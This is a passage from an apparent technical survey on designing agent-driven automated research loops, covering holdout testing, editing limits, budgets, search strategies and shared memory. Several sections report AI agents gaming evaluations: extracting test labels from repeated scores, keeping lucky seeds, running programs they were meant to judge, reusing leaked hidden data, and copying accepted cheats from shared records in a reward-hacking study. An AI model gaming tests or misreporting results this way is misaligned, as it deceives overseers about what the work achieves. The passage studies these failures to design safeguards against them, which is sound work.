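The Anthropic study, published in April 2026, shows what happens without such protection. Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It stands in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered:

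$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and a student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, each starting from a different research direction, worked in parallel for five days. The work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. The agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the gap on a task of judging which of two chat responses is better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

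The test labels were on a remote server, and the agents could submit predictions and receive scores as often as they liked. They kept the results of lucky seeds and extracted test labels from the scores. Sometimes they also used the luckiest model to train the next one. They found patterns in the datasets that predicted the right label without the teacher's help. On a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge and so learned which were correct.

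None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of searching. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. This is plausible because the amount luck adds to the best candidate's score grows slowly with the number of submissions. An agent with 100 submissions gets most of the gain from luck that it would get with 1,000.

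Wen and colleagues concede that the test set had in effect become a validation set, so 0.97 is a score on data that guided the search. The comparison with the human score of 0.23 was also uneven, because the people tuned existing methods while the agents could invent their own and had far more attempts. The team chose the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to game, but the published result does not show how much luck or gaming contributed. The transfer tests are better evidence, and their results were mixed. Of the two methods the team tried on mathematics and coding, one worked on both and the other failed on coding.

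### What independent holdouts confirmed and rejected

Ning and colleagues kept the search and the final test strictly apart. Their agents, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, worked on ten tasks from Matbench, a public collection of materials datasets. Each of seven separate searches could change only one part of the prediction program: the features it calculates, the model, the way it represents chemical elements, or the training data. The agents made 701 attempts in all.

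During the search, the agents received a score from five-fold cross-validation. The evaluator divides the search data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. It then averages the five results, which makes the score less dependent on one lucky split than a single test would be. When a search ended, the team froze the winning code and scored it on a holdout that no agent had seen.

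For nine of the ten tasks, the option that looked best during the search was also the best on the holdout. Each task had only four or five options, but picking at random would have found the best one on only about 2.3 tasks. The exception was predicting how easily a material splits into thin layers. The search had cut the error from 42.85 to 38.79, but on the holdout the chosen change did slightly worse than the starting program, with an error of 26.11 against 25.53. That holdout had only 128 examples, the fewest of the six tasks that used crystal structure.

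The holdout also exposed a false gain. One search had added more detailed representations of chemical elements to the crystal-structure tasks, which improved the search score by an average of 1.4% over six tasks but made the holdout score 3.0% worse. The mistake would not have affected the final choices, because the other searches had found better options for all six tasks. But a team that had run only this search, with no holdout, would have reported an improvement.

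A later result from the same study is slightly less trustworthy because the team used the holdout scores to decide what to try, then tested it on the same data. After seeing those scores, the team combined the best feature changes with the best model changes, and the average improvement on the crystal-structure tasks rose from 19.0% to 26.3%. The bias is probably small, since the team tried only one combination and changed nothing afterwards.

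Shin's 661 experiments at the Philadelphia Fed had more mixed results. Only two of the three winning methods still beat the plain average on the later quarters, and even the best had a p-value of 0.127, meaning a method with no real advantage would do this well about one time in eight. The published methods Shin used for comparison also did less well in the later period. The strongest method's error, relative to the plain average, rose from 0.916 in the original period to 0.974 in the later one. People had found that method without an agent loop, so a drop on new data does not by itself show that an agent overfitted.

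Shin describes a good holdout result as a guardrail, not as proof, because the agent's model may also have memorized data from the later quarters during training.

### One test to choose and another to judge

The alignment study shows how to use two kinds of held-out evidence without confusing them. Besides the benchmarks the agents were optimising, each problem had another that was hidden from them. The top methods' gains on this hidden benchmark, mentioned earlier, were fair evidence because it had not been used to rank the methods.

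Chen and colleagues then also used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, picking the one that scored highest. This made the benchmark a selection set and biased the chosen method's score on it upwards. They therefore judged the method with a Petri audit, which they had not used for selection. The audit also differed from the benchmarks in format and content, so it could expose a method that had learned only to answer benchmark questions.

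The same test can serve a different purpose in another experiment. When the researchers trained the larger models, the agents optimised a Petri audit directly, so an independent evaluation would have required a different kind of test.

A final test sometimes crashes for reasons unrelated to the method's quality, such as a missing software package. The designer needs to set a rule for repairs beforehand, or they give the agent another chance to improve the method. In *Scientist World* (2026), the agent gets five turns to fix such problems, during which it cannot edit the method or the hidden evaluator.

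If the test runs properly and the winner fails, the designer may want the agent to continue searching. The final set then becomes part of the search, so the next winner has to be tested on a new one. Setting aside several final sets is easiest before the first run, while there is still unused data. Otherwise the designer has to collect more, which in some fields means waiting, as with Shin's 36 held-out quarters, which took nine years to accumulate.

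## Deciding what the agent may change and how much it may spend

Every candidate uses computing time and model calls, and every score the agent gets back makes the search data a little less trustworthy. The designer therefore has to decide before the run which changes the agent may try and how much it may spend on them. For both limits, a narrow setting gives up the benefits of a wide one, and vice versa.

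| Choice | What a narrow setting gains | What a wide setting gains |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may edit | Fewer things can break, and the cause of a gain is easier to find | Solutions the designer had not considered |
| Tools and outside sources | The result is more clearly the agent's own, and the run is easier to repeat | Published methods the agent need not reinvent |
| Starting point | A working program, so the first experiment can already measure an improvement | Only a task description, so no existing design steers the search |
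| Cost of one experiment | More experiments for the same money | A fair test for changes that pay off slowly |
| Cost of the whole run | Cheaper mistakes and less reuse of the data | Time to recover from a dead end |

### Limits on editing

The simplest limit is a list of files, or of marked blocks within a file, that the agent may edit. The evaluator can enforce it by copying only those parts into its own clean version of the project, so that edits anywhere else have no effect.

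File permissions cannot enforce a rule about methods. In the alignment study, Chen and colleagues banned training data that came from a stronger model or from any benchmark. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked each program before training and approved it only if it followed the rules. Approval applied to that exact code, and the evaluator scored only approved code. Shin's rule against combining methods had no such check, and all three runs broke it.

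A narrow search space can still contain good solutions. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. They let the agent change only the training data, to keep experiments fast and cheap. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent had optimised for that audit directly, so the 65% probably overstates the solution's performance somewhat.

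The same limit may have excluded the most useful changes. In a run on a small model, the researchers restricted either the training objective or the data and concluded that the objective was what mattered.

### Outside sources and the starting point

EurekAgent's agents can search the web and look for existing open-source solutions. This access is sensible if the designer only wants a faster program, but it makes a record score harder to interpret. EurekAgent's circle-packing score equals that of the best known strict arrangement plus the full tolerance, and an agent with web access may not have had to find that arrangement itself. Farahbakhsh and colleagues allowed web search on only two of AgentDiscover's tasks and gave the competing system the same access.

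Chen and colleagues tested the value of outside sources by removing them one at a time from the search for a way to reduce sycophancy. Without the literature survey that other agents normally wrote before the search, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap, down from 29.4%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference, perhaps because the survey already contained most of what the agents needed. But each condition was run only once, and the complete system closed only 23.3% of the gap in another of these comparisons, so chance could explain much of the drop seen without the survey.

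Agents may also ignore what they are given. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) gave two research agents a deliberately misleading analysis of their data. One of them, AIDE, acknowledged it in 21% of cases and let it affect the choice of variables in only 5%. The researchers conclude that current agents make little use of data analysis. An agent that recognised the analysis as wrong would have behaved the same way, so a test with an accurate analysis would be more informative.

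An agent's own early work can steer it as strongly as a starting program can. In AgentDiscover, an agent that decides it is stuck writes down a lesson and ends its session, and a new agent continues with the same records but an empty context. After more than five candidates without progress, a reset raised the chance and size of the next improvement. But the agents chose when to reset, so they may have done so when they were already close to a new idea.

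### The cost of one experiment

Karpathy's five-minute limit makes experiments comparable only on one machine, because faster hardware can change which method wins. Suppose one training script reaches a loss of 1.00 after five minutes and then stops improving, while another reaches 1.02 after five minutes and 0.97 after ten. The first script wins, but on a processor twice as fast, the second would reach 0.97 within the five minutes and win.

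Fixing the amount of training data instead would give the same ranking on both machines, but the agent could then make every training step slower without lowering its score. Fixing the number of arithmetic operations prevents that but doesn't account for how efficiently the hardware performs them. A time limit is the right choice when people will use the result on the same kind of machine.

The same kernel can take different times on two processors of the same model. The AgentDiscover paper lists a kernel by TTT-Discover, a system that keeps training its model during the search, at 2,198 microseconds on an A100 processor. Xin and colleagues timed TTT-Discover's kernel at 2,248 microseconds on their own A100, 2.3% slower. Their best kernel took 2,005 microseconds on that machine, and AgentDiscover's took 2,080 on its own team's A100. These two times differ by less than 4%, so a reliable ranking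 would require timing both kernels on one machine.

To choose a time limit for experiments, a designer can take five or six variants whose full-length results are already known and run them for shorter times. The shortest time that still ranks them correctly is a reasonable limit. Some problems can't be studied in short runs, however. Chen and colleagues expect certain alignment failures to appear only when a model works for days, which would rule out 30-minute experiments.

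### The cost of a run

EurekAgent has separate time limits for proposing ideas and for carrying them out. In circle packing, each round allowed 20 minutes for proposals and then two hours for up to three agents working in parallel. Five rounds could therefore take 11 hours and 40 minutes, plus the preparation session. An agent can check the remaining time at any point. If a deadline is close and required files are missing, the system prompts it to stop exploring and write them.

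The system also tracks the cost of model use but doesn't show agents the total. When the cost reaches its limit, the system stops the run and saves the workspace. Agents are warned only about time, so the cost limit can cut one off in the middle of an edit. A designer should therefore set the cost limit above what a run is likely to spend within its time limits. An interrupted run can resume with its remaining budget, and a person can grant more time. Xin and colleagues did not test the system without these controls, so it is unknown how much they help.

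Running several agents at once saves time but not necessarily money. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared one agent with four on a database transaction scheduling task, using five runs of each. The four agents reached good solutions sooner, but there was no clear difference at equal spending.

### Fixed rules for choosing what to build on

A designer can also limit the agent's control over the search by letting a fixed program choose which earlier candidates to build on, as in AlphaEvolve. Most such programs use some combination of three methods.

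MAP-Elites sorts candidates into niches, such as short and long programs, and keeps the best in each, so an unusual approach can survive while another kind scores higher. Islands are separate populations that occasionally exchange candidates, which makes it harder for one early success to take over the whole search. Tree search treats each edit as a branch growing from the program it changed. A common rule, called UCT, continues the branch with the highest value of

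$$\bar{s}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the branch's average score, $n_i$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries, and $c$ sets how much to explore. After 100 tries with $c = 0.1$, a branch tried 50 times with an average of 0.80 gets a value of 0.83. One tried twice with an average of 0.70 gets 0.85, so the search returns to the neglected branch.

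In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 fixed strategies built from parts like these. Their baseline kept editing the best program so far. They used 12 pairings of four open models with three mathematical problems and generated more than 3.1 million model outputs.

No strategy was reliably better than the baseline. The strongest edited the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one otherwise. Its p-value was 0.023 before correcting for the number of strategies and 0.678 after. The correction matters because, with 30 strategies, one will often look that good by luck. The full OpenEvolve recipe, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve with MAP-Elites and islands, came last.

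Each strategy had only five runs per pair, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement. The models were also far weaker than today's best. Gupta and colleagues gave each strategy the same number of model outputs, not the same amount of money. OpenEvolve's prompts cost more because they include extra programs, so it would probably have looked worse at equal cost.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examine how many tokens, the units of text that models read and write, those prompts use. They replayed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks and compared them with independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from the task description alone. Each candidate took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens in the evolutionary systems and 4,000 to 6,000 with independent sampling. Comparing equal numbers of candidates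 therefore gave the evolutionary systems about six times as many tokens.

At equal token cost, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. The goal in that problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The evolutionary systems were still improving when the comparison ended, so a larger budget might favour them more. Even so, a batch of independent samples is a cheap way to test whether a task needs an elaborate search.

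### Letting the agent direct the search

EurekAgent and AgentDiscover let the agent choose what to build on. AgentDiscover's agents often queried its database for how many times each idea had been tried and how well it had done, which is the information UCT uses. They also looked for information that no standard rule uses. For example, one agent searched the notes of earlier sessions for algorithms that had been recommended in several sessions but never tried.

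Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared five systems at equal spending on Anthropic's kernel-building task, where fewer clock cycles are better. All five used Claude Opus 5.

| System | What chooses the earlier work to build on | Cycles after $25 | Cycles after $118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | The agent | 1,016 | 960 |
| EvoX | A program that revises its own rule | 1,225 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | The agent | 1,257 | 1,148 |
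| ShinkaEvolve | A fixed program | 1,344 | 1,156 |
| OpenEvolve | A fixed program | 1,248 | 1,174 |

Each system ran twice, and the slower of AgentDiscover's two results beat every other system's best. But CORAL, which also lets agents direct the search, did worse than EvoX both times. The advantage of letting agents direct the search is clearer in the results on five past programming contests. At equal spending of $120 to $200 per contest, AgentDiscover came first and CORAL second in all five, ahead of EvoX and OpenEvolve. AgentDiscover's programs would have beaten every human entrant in the original contests.

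AgentDiscover's advantage may come from its agents' ability to write tools and run private experiments before they submit anything, rather than from choosing what to build on. In OpenEvolve, the model just writes the next program. A cleaner test would give the same coding agent the same tools and let a fixed rule pick its starting candidate. AgentDiscover also matched or beat the other systems on 11 further tasks, but the only limit there was 100 submitted candidates, and private experiments didn't count toward it.

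Wen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion while developing their weak-to-strong agents. Agents given a fixed sequence of planning, coding, testing and full training did worse than agents given no sequence, because the sequence led them to run full experiments before doing a quick check of whether an idea made sense. They describe this as a consistent pattern in development runs that they did not confirm at full scale.

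### More runs or longer runs

The designer still has to decide how to split the budget between more runs and longer ones. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined every split up to 40 runs of 200 candidates. With a tenth of that budget, EvoX did best on a server-scheduling task with four runs of 196 candidates, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. On a data-transfer task, EvoX was the worst of three systems with one run each but the best with forty. Someone comparing the systems by a single run, as many papers do, would have picked the wrong one. The best split is also hard to know in advance.

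Gupta and colleagues suggest starting many runs and stopping the weak ones. Scores a tenth of the way through a run were weak predictors of the final result, but halfway through, the correlation was above 0.7 for 11 of the 12 pairs. In simulations based on recorded runs, their best schedule started 12 runs with different strategies and cut them to five, two and one at successive quarters, equivalent to five full runs in total. Its average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline.

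About 87% of that gain came from the Heilbronn problem, where evolution also clearly beat sampling. The schedule made almost no difference on the other two problems. How a designer organises the search seems to matter mainly on tasks where a good program can keep improving for a long time.

### Giving agents different directions

When several agents work in parallel, they may all settle on the same idea. Wen and colleagues ran one team of nine agents with a different, loosely described research direction for each, and another team with no assigned directions. They had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families and measured variety by entropy:

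$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of agents working on family $k$. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.17 bits, and nine in the same family give zero. The undirected team soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The directed team stayed spread across more families, improved faster and reached a higher final score.

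Chen and colleagues later found no such benefit. Thirty runs that each started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five parallel agents five different human ideas did not help either. Variety stayed flat or fell slightly during the main runs while scores kept rising. On power seeking, 95% of the methods used the same general approach, training the model to prefer one answer over another.

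The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

- **The kind of direction.** Wen and colleagues assigned vague directions and let agents work out the details. When they tried specific ideas written in advance, performance was much worse. Chen and colleagues assigned specific ideas, although an agent could abandon one after a fair try.
- **What the agents already knew.** The later agents all read a literature survey first, so a team without assigned directions already had a broad choice of methods.
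- **The problem.** Sycophancy and jailbreaks have published remedies, and agents that converge on a good remedy lose little. Weak-to-strong supervision had no comparably successful method to converge on.

The positive result could also be due to chance, since it rests on one team per condition. The weak-to-strong agents could exploit the test set, and a more varied team may have found more ways to do so. The 30-run comparison is statistically stronger, but it tests whether human guidance helps, not whether variety does. Variety stayed flat during the main runs, but that is weak evidence too, because it doesn't show how a more varied team would have done.

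To test this directly, researchers could give teams working on the same problem no directions, vague directions or specific directions, each with and without a literature survey, and run several teams in each condition. Until someone does this, giving vague directions is a precaution that takes little effort on a problem with no established solution. On a well-studied problem, a literature survey is probably a better use of the effort.

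### Repeated programs and silent failures

Agents waste part of their budget repeating earlier mistakes. Au and colleagues ran AIDE, which organises its attempts as a tree, ten times on each of nine prediction tasks, with two hours per run. In 46.0% of its attempts, AIDE hit a bug that had already appeared in the same run. The agent working on one branch could not see the errors from another.

In one run, the agent's first program used an option that the installed library version no longer accepted. The agent then wrote nearly identical code 72 more times, and only two of its 74 programs worked. Au and colleagues added a shared list of known errors and their fixes, which the agent received before writing each program. Repeated bugs fell to 7.8% of attempts. On the task with the outdated option, 31 of 39 programs worked, and the score on test data rose from 0.875 to 0.952. All these runs used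 GPT-5-mini, and a stronger model might notice such a mistake sooner.

Without the list, 17 of the 90 runs ended with no valid result, compared with none when the agent had it. A separate experiment used Thompson sampling to choose which branch to continue. The program keeps a range of plausible values for each branch's quality, draws a random value from each range and continues the branch with the highest draw. Failures shift a branch's range downwards, so the program gradually stops choosing it. Thompson sampling cut the number of runs without a valid result from 33 of 90 to 15.

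Average scores can hide such failures. On the task S5E8, all ten of AIDE's runs with the list of errors succeeded, while four of the ten without it produced nothing. AIDE averaged 0.967 with the list and 0.969 without it, but the second average leaves out the four failed runs.

Counting a failed run as zero can mislead in the opposite direction. In another experiment, Au and colleagues instructed AIDE to spend more of its budget tuning its models' settings, and reported gains of up to 0.388 on S5E8 and 0.218 on a task called S5E12. The gains would be almost exactly this large if failed runs had counted as zero and the instructions had only made every run finish. On S5E8, four failures in ten at a typical score of 0.969 would account for 0.388. On S5E12, three in ten at 0.727 would account for 0.218. The instructions probably made AIDE more reliable on these two tasks without making its models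 much better. Separate figures for the share of runs that finished and the average score of those runs would have made the difference clear.

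## Shared memory within and between runs

The list of errors that stopped AIDE from repeating its bugs is a small example of shared memory. Most research loops keep much more, including programs, scores and advice, because an agent forgets everything when its session ends. These records save later agents from repeating mistakes, but they can also pass on false conclusions and ways to cheat.

### How long a record lasts

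Akhbari sorts memory by who can read it and how long it survives. An agent's private memory is mainly its context window and its own notes. Memory shared during a run, such as a message log, disappears when the run ends. Memory carried between runs can be a library of reusable routines, a database of past candidates or a summary of earlier results. A system without memory between runs can still improve during a run, but in each new run it has to rediscover what it learned in the last one.

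If agents in a second run read the first run's programs, the two runs are one longer search, and finding the same solution twice is not independent confirmation. The Quran team discarded several runs for this reason. Held-out scores should never be stored in memory that agents can read, because the scores would then guide the search.

### Where systems keep their records

EurekAgent uses ordinary files and Git history as shared memory. Xin and colleagues tell its agents to describe in every Git commit the current solution and what changed. After each round, the system ranks all valid submissions and updates a file that the next round's agents read.

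In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the nine agents in the weak-to-strong study had a forum for their findings and a separate store for their code. Anthropic kept both outside the agents' sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a results table with one row per experiment, and the system could add rows but not change existing ones. AgentDiscover stores its history in a graph database that links each candidate to its parents, the ideas it used and the session that produced it.

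| Form | What it makes easy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Version-control history | Recovering exact code and seeing each change | Scores and failed ideas are hard to search |
| Results table | Comparing scores, costs and failures | A row has little room for explanation |
| Forum with code snapshots | Explaining a finding to other agents | Posts can contain unchecked claims and take long to read |
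| Ranked archive | Finding a strong program to build on | It hides failures and puts an undetected cheat at the top |
| Queryable database | Questions that combine ideas, parents and scores | It takes more work to build, and agents must write correct queries |

For a run of a hundred experiments, a results table plus Git is probably enough. An agent can read a hundred rows at once, so a database wouldn't save it much.

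### What one record should contain

Whatever form the shared memory takes, a later session should be able to tell from it what an earlier one tried, under which conditions and with what result, and ten fields are enough to record this.

| Field | What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The change, the reason for it and the predicted effect, written before scoring | Telling a deliberate test from a failed attempt at a record |
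| Parent candidate | The program this one started from | Finding everything that inherited a defect |
| Code | The exact program and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its text | Running it again and spotting duplicates |
| Evaluator version | A hash of the scoring program and its settings | Comparing only scores that mean the same thing |
| Data version | A hash of the data and the split | The same |
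| Seeds | Every seed used, with its own score | Recognising a lucky result |
| Score | Each metric separately, and the size of any missed limit | Seeing what a near miss would need |
| Cost | Model spending, computing time and the time of each stage | Seeing how much room is left in the budget |
| Failure type | A label from a fixed list and the last line of the error | Separating a bad idea from a bug or a broken machine |
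| Lesson | One or two sentences that name the experiments behind them | Letting a later session check the advice |

AgentDiscover and the specialist study both ask the agent for a prediction before each submission. In a run outside their main experiments, Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that an agent had used these predictions to list every candidate a session had submitted expecting it to score below the record, and the hypothesis each one tested. A ranking by score would have shown these experiments as failures.

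Neither study lists an evaluator version among a candidate's fields. This does no harm while the whole run uses one evaluator, but it matters once the evaluator is repaired and the old records are kept. In AgentDiscover's signal-processing task, for example, the invalid two-sample answer outscored all the valid ones, so an archive that mixed scores from before and after the repair would still rank it above them.

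AgentDiscover identifies each candidate by the hash of its program, so submitting the same program twice never creates a second entry. If the evaluator is noisy, a designer should store each evaluation separately under the program's entry. Otherwise the archive keeps at most one of the repeat evaluations.

### Separating observations from claims

An agent can misreport its work, even unintentionally, so AgentDiscover records what the system observed separately from what the agent claimed. The server writes the score and links each candidate to the session that submitted it. It determines which session is calling and ignores any identity the agent gives.

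The agent declares which earlier candidates it built on and which files it used. The server checks only that these exist. After the session, a program records from the transcript which candidates and files the agent retrieved. If an agent retrieved a candidate and then submitted something very similar without naming it as a parent, a person can see both the retrieval and the omission. A mismatch isn't proof of dishonesty, because each session also inherits the previous session's program in its working folder.

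Agents can run any query that reads the database, but the database rejects queries that would change it. They can add to it only through a few fixed tools for submitting a candidate, naming an idea or writing a lesson. An agent therefore cannot raise an old score or erase a failure. It can still write a wrong lesson, and the server cannot check whether a lesson is correct.

### The cost of reading and of starting afresh

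Storing records takes almost no resources, but an agent uses tokens on everything it reads. Farahbakhsh and colleagues measured this by replaying eight AgentDiscover sessions with the same history in plain files. They compared the two versions of each session up to the first submitted candidate, because a new session does most of its reading before then.

With the database, a session made 28 model calls on average in this phase, read 2.8 million tokens and cost $4.10. With files, it made 1.4 times as many calls and read 1.3 times as many tokens. In all eight sessions with files, the agent wrote a script to rebuild the leaderboard, which takes one query in the database. A ranked file like EurekAgent's would have removed some of this work, so the comparison overstates the advantage of a database over well-organised files. It also measured only the resources used for reading, not whether the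 agents later found better solutions.

These costs help determine when to replace an agent with a fresh one. Every model call processes the whole context again, so each step costs more as the session grows. From the fifth candidate on, AgentDiscover's server estimates whether a new session would be cheaper and, if so, advises the agent to stop unless it has a very promising idea. But a new session costs about $4 before it submits anything, so frequent resets would waste money on a short task.

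Resets may also help the search. In one AgentDiscover run on a data-transfer task, every improvement came right after a reset, but the agents chose when to reset again, so the cause is unclear.

A better-controlled experiment tested an optional second agent that reads the transcripts of finished sessions and writes advice on how to search. Farahbakhsh and colleagues copied each of five runs at three points and gave the advice only to the copies. The next session beat the previous best within two candidates in 73% of the copies, compared with 33% without advice. After two more sessions, the advised version was ahead in 10 of the 15 pairs, tied in 2 and behind in 3.

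The searching agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the advice, so some of the benefit may come from the stronger model's knowledge rather than from memory of past sessions. Having Haiku write the advice too would separate the two effects.

### What memory adds

Ning and colleagues ran the most direct test of shared records. Their main task, Parameter Golf, is to train a small language model that predicts text as well as possible. Training and evaluation may each take up to ten minutes on eight graphics processors, and the model and its code must together fit in 16 megabytes. Ten agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, each specialising in one part of the program, such as the architecture or the optimiser. Before each session, each agent received the best results so far, a summary of earlier hypotheses and the ten most recent experiments.

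For comparison, the researchers ran the same ten specialists without these records. The agents still had the best program, its score and the same background notes. The researchers removed the records from the instructions and also blocked shell commands aimed at the record files, because agents in the normal run often looked up the records on their own. Of the shell commands from that run that the researchers could analyse, 57.9% were aimed at those files.

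| First 200 experiments | Improvements | Best loss (start: 1.0810) | Exceeded the evaluation time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with records | 16 | 1.0731 | 19.0% |
| Ten specialists without records | 3 | 1.0774 | 61.5% |
| Ten identical agents with records | 10 | 1.0745 | 59.0% |

Without records, the specialists made less than half the progress and found no improvements in their last 125 experiments. Ning and colleagues attribute much of this to the time limit. The best program already took nearly the full ten minutes to evaluate, but only agents with the records could see that. This explanation is incomplete, because the ten identical agents had records and exceeded the limit almost as often as the specialists without records. The identical agents still found ten improvements, so the records must have helped in other ways, unless the difference is due to chance, which is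 possible because each row is a single run.

Part of the benefit could also have come from a single line of text giving the best program's evaluation time. A fourth condition, with that time in the instructions but no records, would show how much the rest of the history helps. Until that is tested, designers should show agents how close the current best program is to every limit, whether or not the agents can read the full records.

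A failed experiment can lead to a successful one if its record includes enough detail. In experiment 587, an agent added a term to the loss used while the model adapts during evaluation. This gave a loss of 1.072431, but the submission was 2,056 bytes too large. The record included the exact excess. Experiment 596 kept the idea, made the code smaller and produced a valid submission with a loss of 1.072251. If the record had contained only the word "failed", agents reading it would not have known how close the idea was to working.

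Another task was to train an image classifier as fast as possible with an average accuracy of at least 0.96. One candidate took 25.165 seconds but reached only 0.95956. A later one shortened the warm-up, the early stage in which the learning rate rises, and passed with 0.96008 in 25.146 seconds. The difference in accuracy is about five images in 10,000, and 81 of the 97 experiments on this task had missed the threshold. The pass may be partly luck, so the lesson that a shorter warm-up repairs accuracy may be unreliable. A record of the result from each seed would help a later agent judge how far to trust that lesson.

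The specialist study also gave each agent a list of changes that had failed or made no clear difference, so that it would not try them again. Such bans can become outdated. On a third task, training a model within 90 minutes, an agent found a faster way to compute attention. Later agents used the time saved to train on more text, which produced the largest single gain. They would have missed that gain if longer training had been banned earlier, when it still exceeded the time limit. Each ban should therefore specify the program and the limit it applies to, and expire when either changes.

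The shared error list that Au and colleagues tested is a much narrower memory. Each entry contains a type of error, the code that caused it and, once an agent has found one, a fix that worked. With the list, AIDE's results reached the top 10% of the human leaderboard in 38 of 90 runs, up from 22. For ML-Master, another research agent, the number rose from 18 to 29. Most of each agent's gain came from one task. AIDE went from no such results to ten out of ten on one prediction task, which accounts for ten of its 16 extra successes. ML-Master did the same on another, which accounts for ten of its 11.

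The experiment did not completely isolate the effect of memory, because the same change also added fixed rules that abandoned a branch after a timeout or an empty log. The median number of steps before AIDE's first valid program also fell from six to zero. Errors recorded later in a run cannot help an agent with its first program, so the list presumably contained some information from the start. Even so, the large drop in repeated bugs is what a shared error list should produce, and keeping one takes few resources.

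### What memory spreads

Agents can copy both good ideas and cheats from shared records. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems from ImpossibleBench, where a faulty test means only a cheat can pass. The instructions forbade code written specially for the tests and told agents to stop and report any task they could not complete. In most experiments, agents could also open a file of their teammates' programs, many labelled accepted or rejected.

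When that file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The teams in this comparison produced their own cheats, so the problems where agents saw one may have been easier to cheat on. Experiments in which Vaid planted the cheats are a fairer test.

| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
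| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example of cheating was enough to change most agents' behaviour, but the increase for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, was much smaller than the jump from 4% to 94%. Luna's starting rate was high, probably because the instructions said that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, although they had seen no cheat. When the record was empty and the instructions left the sentence out, four of 68 cheated. Designers should therefore avoid telling agents that a passing score means their program will be accepted.

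Adding a line to the record that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the agent only cut copying from 96% to 68%. In a further experiment, a model reviewed each program before labelling it. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents copy because the label may act as permission and because the code shows them a method that works. A rejection removes only the permission, since agents can still see the code.

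Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But in *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy*, which Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so designers should test their own model and setup rather than rely on the maker's name.

The effect also carried over to new problems, at least within one session. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem even though its record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. Starting a fresh session may remove most of the influence of an earlier cheat. In a system like AgentDiscover, however, the fresh agent searches the same database and could find the cheat again.

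### How far this applies to research archives

Vaid's record resembles a research archive in the ways that matter for copying. Agents read code that other agents wrote, an automatic check labels it, and they are free to reuse it. Several differences make the 94% a poor forecast for a real research loop, though:

- **Honest work could not succeed.** A cheat was the only passing program an agent could find. Most research tasks also allow honest improvements, which an agent could copy instead.
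- **The tasks were short.** An agent had at most 20 tool calls and either passed or failed. A research agent has time to find other ways of raising a score.
- **The records were small.** An agent saw a few teammates' programs. In an archive of hundreds, it might never open the bad one, unless a ranking put it first.

How far cheating spread also depended heavily on the task. Vaid ran 12 networks of 256 agents each. Each agent saw the unlabelled programs of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on another.

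Exploits have also spread in research loops. In AgentDiscover's workload-balancing task, later candidates reused hidden data that earlier ones had printed. No experiment has yet measured how often agents reuse successful exploits in a research archive, but designers should expect them to do so.

### Admitting, correcting and removing records

Failed experiments are useful to later agents and working cheats are dangerous, so the rules have to treat them differently.

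1. **Admission.** Store every score at once, but do not rank a candidate or call it accepted until it has passed a check that the agent could not see, such as hidden tests.
2. **Correction.** Add a dated correction and keep the original for people to inspect, but show agents only the corrected version.
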